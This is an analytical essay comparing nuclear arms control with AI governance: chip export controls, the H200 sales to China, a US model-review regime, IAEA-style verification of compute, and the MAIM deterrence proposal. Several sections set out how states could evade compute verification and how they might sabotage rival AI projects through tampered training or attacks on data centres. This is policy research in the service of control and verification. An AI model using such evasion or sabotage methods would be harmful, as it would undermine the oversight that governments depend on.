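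The best case for such a project rests on security and control. Intelligence agencies know more than companies about keeping out foreign spies. A single national project would also end the competition among American companies that makes each reluctant to slow down for safety. The AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter complained about this problem. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, elected officials arguably have a better claim than a company's board to decide how to use it.

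The Manhattan Project also had advantages that an AI version would lack. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and could calculate roughly what a bomb would require, whereas AGI has no agreed definition. Many leading AI researchers are foreign citizens, and some would be unable or unwilling to get a security clearance. A government monopoly would also give one president control of a technology that could be used against domestic opponents.

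*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, added the strategic objection that China would respond if the United States openly tried to gain a permanent advantage, and might sabotage the project. The Manhattan Project avoided this because it was secret from Germany and Japan. An AI project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and Congress would have to debate its funding.

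Congress does not appear to have acted on the commission's recommendation. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research, with help from private companies. The mission is meant to speed up science and does not give the government ownership of frontier models. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises likewise often proposed helping American companies.

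### Why the United States chose chips

The US government can restrict the hardware needed to train AI models without owning the models. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on advanced chips and chip-making machines. The controls were meant to stop China from using the technology to modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

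Chips resemble the plants at Oak Ridge more than the ore that Groves tried to buy. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced ones. Sullivan told The Wire China that the first Trump administration had pioneered this approach by blocking the sale of those machines to China, and that his colleagues built on it because they believed computing power was central to progress in AI. They wanted a lead of more than one generation of chips. Controls on the machines are likely to last longer than controls on chips, because a country without the machines cannot easily make its own chips.

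Sullivan called the policy a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses and normal trade in everything else. He contrasted it with a "Cold War-style" policy of selling China no technology at all. CoCom did not ban everything either, so the contrast is smaller than he suggests. A bigger difference is that the United States and China depend on each other. The United States traded relatively little with the Soviet Union, but it buys rare earths and other critical minerals from China. Sullivan said the restrictions were kept narrow partly to discourage severe retaliation, and that China's early response, restrictions on metals such as gallium and germanium, was manageable.

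BIS has had to revise the export controls regularly. A year after the first controls, it changed the technical thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just below them. It also extended licence requirements to more than 40 countries, to prevent Chinese buyers from using middlemen, and added machines to the controls to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they were not allowed to buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as new data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. A chip is just as useful to an engineer working remotely, whereas a country must possess uranium to build a bomb with it.

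BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change it.

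Enforcement depends heavily on what sellers know about their customers. A nuclear regulator would expect a plant operator to know where its plutonium had gone. BIS has blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that authorities investigated for diverting chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) says that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. The committee's Republican majority wrote this account and is plainly hostile to him.

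### The H200: permission, then very few deliveries

In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews each application case by case, whereas it previously presumed it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff when they pass through the United States.

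BIS approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). These figures, which the House committee released in November, include a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. More than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for four companies that are now on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that only one of them, Tencent, was on the list when officials approved the sales.

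Far fewer chips reached their buyers, largely because Beijing discouraged the purchases. In May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use domestic chips. Beijing was also reportedly worried that somebody might tamper with the H200s on their way through the United States. The American government had routed them that way partly so it could legally collect its tariff.

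Deliveries began by July. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation. On 17 November, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive at the time, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping them but did not explain why. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

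Nvidia has not said how many chips the $2.4 billion represents. At a rough guess of $30,000 per chip, it would be 80,000, less than a tenth of the number approved by May. The revenue cannot include all the chips in Hong Kong, because Nvidia would have had to sell them for $4,000 each. So the reversal of American policy was a major formal change, but by December 2026 it had probably added only modestly to China's supply of computing power.

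### Does denial slow a rival or make it self-reliant?

Huang argues that banning chip sales gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market and pushes China to develop its own industry, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he resigned briefly in November, returned as chief executive, and repeated the argument to Congress on 1 December. The dependence could be real, because engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite much of it for another company's chips. Huawei's AI chips have also improved considerably since the controls began. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials came to see controlled sales of an older chip as a way to slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency without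 giving up the American lead.

The case for denying China American chips starts from the same rivalry. Sullivan says Beijing decided to end its dependence on American chips long before the controls, so sales would not change that decision and would help its AI companies in the meantime. He points to Tesla, which entered China hoping for a vast market and ended up with strong Chinese competitors. The head of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has said repeatedly that his main constraint is a shortage of computing power. More chips would also let Chinese companies build data centres abroad and sell their models to the rest of the world. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that sales would boost China's chip industry.

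Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants access to a market that Huang values at $50 billion, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that would use the chips. Huang's predictions of commercial harm, at least, have held up poorly. According to Sullivan, Nvidia complained in 2022, when it was worth less than $400 billion, that the controls would cost it a lot of money. Three years later it was worth several trillion dollars.

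Huang and supporters of denial disagree about whether China would develop its own chips more slowly if it could buy American ones. When Washington offered the H200 in 2026, Beijing limited imports to protect its domestic industry. This counts against Huang, because Beijing seems unwilling to accept the dependence his argument relies on. But Beijing's response should also trouble supporters of denial. A government that leaves hundreds of thousands of powerful chips in storage either doesn't think it needs them urgently or is willing to give up a lot for independence.

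Chinese companies seem more eager for the chips than their government is. They wanted millions of them, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on rented computing power "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The newspaper also describes research that found numerical traces in leading Chinese models. The traces suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. If the research is right, the developers used these chips despite the controls, although the traces cannot show whether they smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

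Denial can slow a country down and make it more self-reliant at the same time. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, expect tighter curbs to reduce the computing power available for the most advanced models and speed up the move to domestic chips for everyday services. A delay is very valuable if the next three years decide who leads in AI, even if it creates a stronger competitor in the 2030s, but that competitor may matter more if the contest has no end point. The Soviet Union offers some support for denial over a longer period, since its computers stayed years behind Western ones throughout the Cold War, but central planning may have held them back as much as CoCom did.

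The two sides could agree more easily on export controls for chip-making equipment than for chips. Selling China an H200 at least takes a customer from Huawei, but selling it a lithography machine would help Huawei's suppliers. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June that controls on chip-making equipment were crucial to the American lead, a position Huang could accept while still wanting to sell chips.

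### Reviewing and restricting the models themselves

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of advanced models to export controls, but the Trump administration never enforced this restriction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule formally removed it. By then, the Trump administration had begun to restrict particular models by other means.

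An executive order of 2 June 2026 established the voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. A classified test of a model's hacking ability determines whether the model qualifies for review, and officials help choose which outside organisations get early access. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created one, because it cites no statute that would allow it.

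Ten days later the administration directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the reasons included a disputed security flaw that an adversary might exploit. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the directive a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts. He noted that Amodei himself wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but with outside assessments and protection against political favouritism.

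The directive treated allies much as the 1946 Act had treated Britain. Cameron Kerry, a former acting secretary of commerce, warned that it would encourage other countries to build their own AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts 46 countries already investing in some 135 such projects. Few of these countries could produce a frontier model soon, but they could switch to open-weight Chinese models at once.

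On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It said this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI does accept some government review, having called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release on the day of the executive order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

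The administration reportedly completed the review framework in early August but had still not published it on 13 October. That day, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered and whether companies could still share them with other governments. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A company that has seen what happened to Anthropic might well hesitate to refuse a request.

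This arrangement resembles the nuclear law of 1954 more than that of 1946, because private companies own the product and the government influences what they may do with it. But reactor companies could read the licensing rules and challenge a decision in court. The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, which is partly why Congress broke it up in 1974. The Trump administration has a similar conflict, because it wants to sell American AI to the world while deciding which models are too dangerous to sell.

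## International inspection and verification

Export controls can slow a rival down without its consent, but a government that wants its rival to stop has to reach an agreement with it and needs a way to check that the rival is complying. In the 1940s governments considered two ways to do this for nuclear technology. An international body could own the dangerous plants and materials, or countries could keep them and let inspectors in. The ownership plan collapsed within a year, while inspection became the basis of the NPT and of the IAEA's safeguards. Recent draft AI treaties mostly copy the inspection model, applying it to chips instead of plutonium.

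### The plan for international ownership

Vannevar Bush, who had run American scientific research during the war, proposed an inspection scheme in November 1945. Countries would share basic science, then admit UN inspectors, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Four months later, consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, decided that inspection would not be enough, because inspectors would have to catch governments misusing plants they were allowed to operate. If only an international body could run such plants, finding one in national hands would prove a violation.

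Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, the most detailed American proposal of the period. Under the plan, a UN Atomic Development Authority would own all uranium and every plant with a military use, and would do its own research, including on weapons. Countries could run power stations on fuel supplied by the authority. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain a large advantage. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation between Washington and Moscow rather than on immediate punishment.

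The consultants wrongly believed that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. A plan for AI that depends on devices nobody has built yet could also fail if those devices prove technically impossible.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote the plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, violators would face swift punishment, possibly an atomic attack, and no country could veto the punishment. Private companies would keep the mines. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

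Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, had seen why Moscow would object to the order of the steps in Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages, he said, were that the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to disclose this information first, after which the United States could withdraw from the plan and keep its bombs. Inspectors would also have found out where the Soviet plants were, at a time when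 some American generals favoured a preventive attack. Moscow also did not trust the UN to be neutral, because the United States and its allies dominated it.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. By August 1945, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many American officials supported international control only weakly because they expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. Even goodwill might not have been enough, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival.

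Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. If Stalin would have rejected any plan, we can learn little from this one's failure about whether international ownership could work between governments that wanted it. We can learn more from the dispute over the order of steps, because a government that thinks it is behind in AI would object, as Wallace did, to a treaty that began by counting its chips and dealt with the leader's advantage last.

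International ownership would also be harder to arrange for AI, which private companies already build and sell, than for nuclear technology in 1946, when it had no civilian industry. This helps explain why most people drafting treaties prefer to leave the data centres with their owners and send in inspectors.

### How safeguards work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, returned to the idea of inspection. Its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The NPT, in force since 1970, greatly expanded the agency's job. The agency checks whether countries keep the promises they made in the treaty, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) offers this division of labour as a model for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that countries that accepted safeguards got help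 with peaceful technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

Safeguards have four steps:

1. Declare: the country reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and keeps records of every later movement.
2. Measure: inspectors weigh and sample the material and compare the results with the records.
3. Seal: they put seals on containers and leave cameras running, so that they do not have to measure everything again on the next visit.
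4. Inspect: they come back, sometimes at short notice, and can ask to see places that the country has not declared.

The second step is a form of bookkeeping. For any period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The difference between the nuclear material a plant's records show and the amount inspectors measure should be zero, but measurements are never exact, so inspectors need to know how large a discrepancy matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, its records could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody has stolen anything. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to help detect thefts that the records could miss.

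IAEA inspections are good at checking what a country has declared. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Undeclared work is much harder to find. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had regularly visited. The IAEA then obtained wider powers, though only in countries that agree to them. It can report a country to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

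Inspections under an AI treaty between the United States and China would also have to begin with those two leading powers. The IAEA, by contrast, works mostly in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites it may inspect.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on inspections as part of a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments could detect a test in the atmosphere from a great distance, but seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site.

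*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than a figure from a seismologist. Inspections were also an opportunity to spy. The two sides disagreed about procedures and treaty language too. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which both countries continued for more than 25 years.

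The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a complete ban on nuclear testing. They could already detect most violations, but they failed to agree on a ban because they could not detect the rest from outside. Negotiators on AI could easily end up in the same position, with limits on the enormous data centres that satellites can see and none on work that only an inspector in the building could check. Even a partial agreement might be worth having, since the 1963 treaty ended both countries' tests in the atmosphere and the fallout from them.

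### What would the inspectors count?

Inspectors would ideally measure how dangerous a model is, but nobody has a reliable way to do so. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as what they inspect, whereas AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count. Algorithms, training data and model weights are all easy to copy and hide.

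In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari of the University of Chester summarises the usual case for controlling compute. Large training runs use so much electricity that others can detect them, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and both chips and operations can be counted. The supply chain is also very narrow. ASML has no competitor, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced chips, and three firms make the special memory they need.

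Chips are an imperfect analogue of plutonium. They are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, a limitation that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses. An operator can also switch a chip from permitted to prohibited work without removing it from the inventory, so inspectors would need to know how the chips were used as well as how many there were.

The number of chips that matters also changes over time. Suppose a treaty prohibits a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, a reasonable figure for an Nvidia H100 in a large cluster. The training run then takes

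5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds.

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a developer who wants to finish in that time needs about 145,000 chips. Suppose that algorithms improve so that each year the same capability takes a third as much computation, though real progress could be faster or slower. The electricity figures below are based on 10 megawatts for every 10,000 chips.

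| Years after the treaty | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | 145 megawatts |
| 1 | 48,000 | 48 megawatts |
| 2 | 16,000 | 16 megawatts |
| 3 | 5,400 | 5 megawatts |
| 4 | 1,800 | 2 megawatts |

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has fallen much more slowly than the number of chips in the table. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and the US government has since said that 4 can be enough. That is a reduction of one-third over several decades, while the number of chips falls by two-thirds in the first year.

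A treaty could lower its threshold every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have more and smaller sites to watch. The existing drafts disagree widely about where to start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that set a limit on training. The strictest, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition to prevent its premature development. The two most permissive drafts set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. On the assumptions above, a 100-day run takes about 290 chips at the strict limit and 290,000 at the permissive one. The strict limit is also far below what the largest models of 2025 took to train, which is why Scher and colleagues want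 to monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

The falling numbers will gradually make a treaty ineffective if it is meant to keep everyone below a certain level of danger. They matter less if the treaty is meant to stop one country from surprising another with a far more powerful model, because the biggest clusters remain the most important thing to watch. Daley considers an agreement of this second kind, in which the United States and China could both keep developing AI but would declare every training run above a threshold and let each other monitor it. He thinks such an agreement is plausible only if neither country expects a temporary lead to become permanent.

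### Checking the chips that inspectors know about

No government has yet agreed to any such checks. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the AI dialogue Washington and Beijing announced in September includes no verification. Two months later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concluded that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries would require more research and testing.

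*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes three tasks inspectors would have: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a model's safety test results are genuine.

A chip registry would help with the first job by giving every AI chip an identity number and recording its movements from the factory to the data centre and eventually to destruction, much as the IAEA tracks plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips because so few companies make them, and governments could halt production if necessary. Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect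 that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. If those were as powerful as H100s, they would fill almost seven clusters of the size in the example.

A registry can contain false entries, so inspectors would also want to check where a chip is. One method is to time how long the chip takes to answer a query from a trusted server. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the answer, making the chip look farther away, but could not speed it up. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method can reveal that a chip has left the country, but not what it is calculating. *Near-Term Verification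 Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes it as new but not invasive, and site visits as established but invasive. The paper is about export controls, which could serve as a trial for the methods a treaty would need.

Data-centre inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips, check them against the registry and confirm that machines which should be off are off. But visits take a lot of labour and show only what is happening that day. Koopmanschap and Barten would therefore give inspectors permanent access to known sites and install tamper-proof cameras. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the power cut off. This would probably work technically, but they leave out the legal, commercial and political difficulties. A government would be reluctant to let foreigners shut down its largest data centres because of an unresolved doubt.

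Inspectors could also try to infer what the chips are doing from power use and network traffic, as Khanna's proposed treaty would require. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to disguise it. Its accuracy against someone determined to hide training is unknown. Training a model is also becoming harder to distinguish from running it, because developers now do some training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts, which involves running the model a great deal.

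The most precise check would be a meter built into the chip. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are designed for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could tamper with them. A more secure design puts a second processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that goes in and out of the AI chip and destroys its secret keys if anyone breaks in. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that on-chip meters had no working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough data centres have the new chips. Even on the shortest of these timelines, the example's training run would need only about 340 chips by the end, at the rate in the table.

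Ansari argues that the meters would be useful even if they could be broken, as long as breaking them always left a mark. This seems right, because a thief can cut an IAEA seal with pliers but has trouble hiding the cut.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that could be attached to chips already in use. The developer would declare a training run and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors could then rerun parts of it on a separate cluster that both countries trusted and check whether the results matched. Devices on the network cables could compare the data passing between chips with the declared work. Power meters would show roughly how much computing the site had done, and the declared work should add up to that total. This comparison is the closest equivalent to the IAEA's bookkeeping. It would reveal a large undeclared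 run at a known site, but a smaller one might be lost in the measurement error, like the 80 kilograms of plutonium.

Baker and colleagues say they found a plausible way to deal with every practical problem they identified, but that a cheat could probably get around both the on-chip and the attached devices until research has progressed substantially. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty soon should give more weight to that limitation.

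### Finding the chips they do not know about

Satellites are good at finding large data centres, mainly because of the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the equipment resembles what a hotel or supermarket has on its roof. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test discussed by Koopmanschap and Barten, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

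Electricity records could help inspectors find large data centres but are less useful for finding small ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to investigate them all. But a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as many medium-sized businesses do, and there are millions of those. Inspectors also cannot tell a training run from a climate simulation from power use alone.

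The prohibited run in the worked example would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about two and a half years. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection threshold of 10,000 chips rests on one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they also based it on the assumption that nobody is hiding a site. With concealment, they say, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

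People who work at a hidden site can reveal it, whatever its size. An Iranian exile group made the secret enrichment plant at Natanz public in 2002. Baker and colleagues recommend programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, all of which could start without new technology. The success of these methods would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were. Small sites are also harder to detect this way, because they employ fewer people. Baker and colleagues describe their verification methods as largely independent of each other. Most technical failures in one method would not affect the others, but shrinking sites would weaken satellites, power records and whistleblowers at once.

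These difficulties are a reason to start early if governments want a treaty. If a registry recorded all new chips from some date, the hidden stock could no longer grow, and its owners would have to rely on old chips that gradually failed. Better algorithms would still let them do more with those chips, which is why the size of the initial hidden stock matters so much.

### Copies, released models and secrets

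One objection to counting chips is that somebody could steal a trained model's weights and run a copy on far fewer chips than the 145,000 needed to train it. Plutonium can be stolen too, but it cannot be copied. A training limit can still prevent new models from being trained, which leaves no new weights to steal. Controls on chips also limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, because running it for millions of users, or as thousands of agents, takes many chips. They would not prevent harm that takes only one copy. The treaty would therefore have to require strong security at every laboratory that it allowed to train powerful models.

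Better security cannot contain open-weight models that are already released, because their developers cannot recall them. At best, a treaty could stop developers from releasing more dangerous models and from improving the existing ones much further. Scher and colleagues would limit additional training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, an amount that 29 chips could complete in 100 days, so inspectors would have very little hope of finding a violation. Ansari lists other ways around a training limit, such as transferring abilities from a large model to a smaller one, or giving a model more computing time when it answers. For models already released, the resilience measures that RAND's players asked for in Viral Uplift look more useful than inspection.

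The danger that inspections would expose secrets helped defeat the plans of 1946 and complicated the negotiations of 1963, and it could be greater with AI. A device that can read a model's weights could copy them, whereas an inspector cannot carry a significant quantity of plutonium out of a reprocessing plant. Daley adds that AI makes it easier to deduce secrets from harmless-looking records. A clever analyst might work out how a company trained its model from the same log used to verify that it obeyed the limit.

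Cryptography can partly solve the problem of verifying compliance without exposing secrets. A developer can give inspectors a digital fingerprint of a file, which can later prove that the file has not changed without revealing its contents. Both countries could examine the monitoring devices before they were installed, and a jointly guarded cluster could report only whether a run matched what was declared. Daley replies that the less inspectors see, the more doubt remains, and that domestic opponents of the treaty will use this doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Something similar happened in the 1963 test ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

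In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" where arms control is difficult, because its civilian and military uses are often identical and inspectors would have to look into both. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by using separate hardware or watermarks. This could make it easier to limit military systems without opening every commercial data centre to inspectors, but it would do much less about a civilian company that trained a dangerous model by accident.

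### Better algorithms leave little trace

A researcher can carry a new algorithm home in her head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could review training at monitored sites for new methods and keep records of the training data, but acknowledges that this cannot rule out progress at secret data centres. Researchers usually have to test their ideas on chips, so the checks on chips would catch some of this work, and colleagues might report some of the rest. But early experiments can be small, and even a larger project may not need a single large site, since companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections.

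This objection has the weakest reply, and it affects everything else because algorithms determine how many chips a cheater needs. Inspection would at best slow algorithmic progress, though that could still be valuable. In the worked example, a treaty has about two and a half years before the prohibited run fits on 10,000 chips. If restrictions on research cut the yearly improvement from threefold to one and a half times, the treaty would have about six and a half years, which might be long enough to develop the on-chip meters and install them widely.

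## Deterrence between rival states

Deterrence appeals to people who doubt that the United States and China will ever agree to inspect each other's data centres. For decades, the United States and the Soviet Union were able to destroy each other, and neither attacked. Some strategists think rival states could restrain each other's AI projects in a similar way.

### What mutual assured destruction required

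Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a situation in which neither side dares to attack because the victim could still destroy the attacker. In the 1960s the Pentagon under Robert McNamara required that the United States, after absorbing a Soviet attack, be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, who disliked the policy, popularised the acronym because he thought the policy was mad.

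MAD depended on four conditions:

- Each side could retaliate after a first strike. Both kept missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not hope to find all at once.
- Each side would know who had struck, because radar and satellites could trace a missile to its launch site.
- Each side could see roughly what forces the other had. From the 1960s, satellites photographed silos and bomber bases.
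- Each side controlled its own weapons.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the effect of retaliation as a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, D the damage from retaliation, and I the upfront cost of acting. The smallest prize worth attacking for is then

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π.

Suppose, for illustration, that I is 10 and D is 1,000. The prize must then be worth more than 1,020 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, and more than 9,100 to justify one with a 10% chance. Submarines lower π and larger arsenals raise D, so both make a strike less attractive.

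The paper's model of a race to AGI assumes that a state does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by waiting, so even a terrible expected disaster (D) does not make any state more cautious. The assumption is strong, since a leader that waits at least delays the danger. But if it is roughly right, fear of AI will not restrain the competitors as fear of nuclear war did, and someone would have to deter them with a threat.

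### A balance of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed such a threat under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang at the time ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, including those with nuclear arsenals. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Either danger gives rivals a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

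Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of ways to do so:

1. Espionage: spies find out what the project is doing and where.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers tamper with the training so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks: hackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power stations that supply it.
4. Physical attacks on data centres, which they think would probably be unnecessary.
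5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The idea of bombing data centres predates MAIM. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, called in 2023 for an international agreement to halt frontier AI, enforced by airstrikes on data centres that broke it. MAIM is supposed to work without such an agreement.

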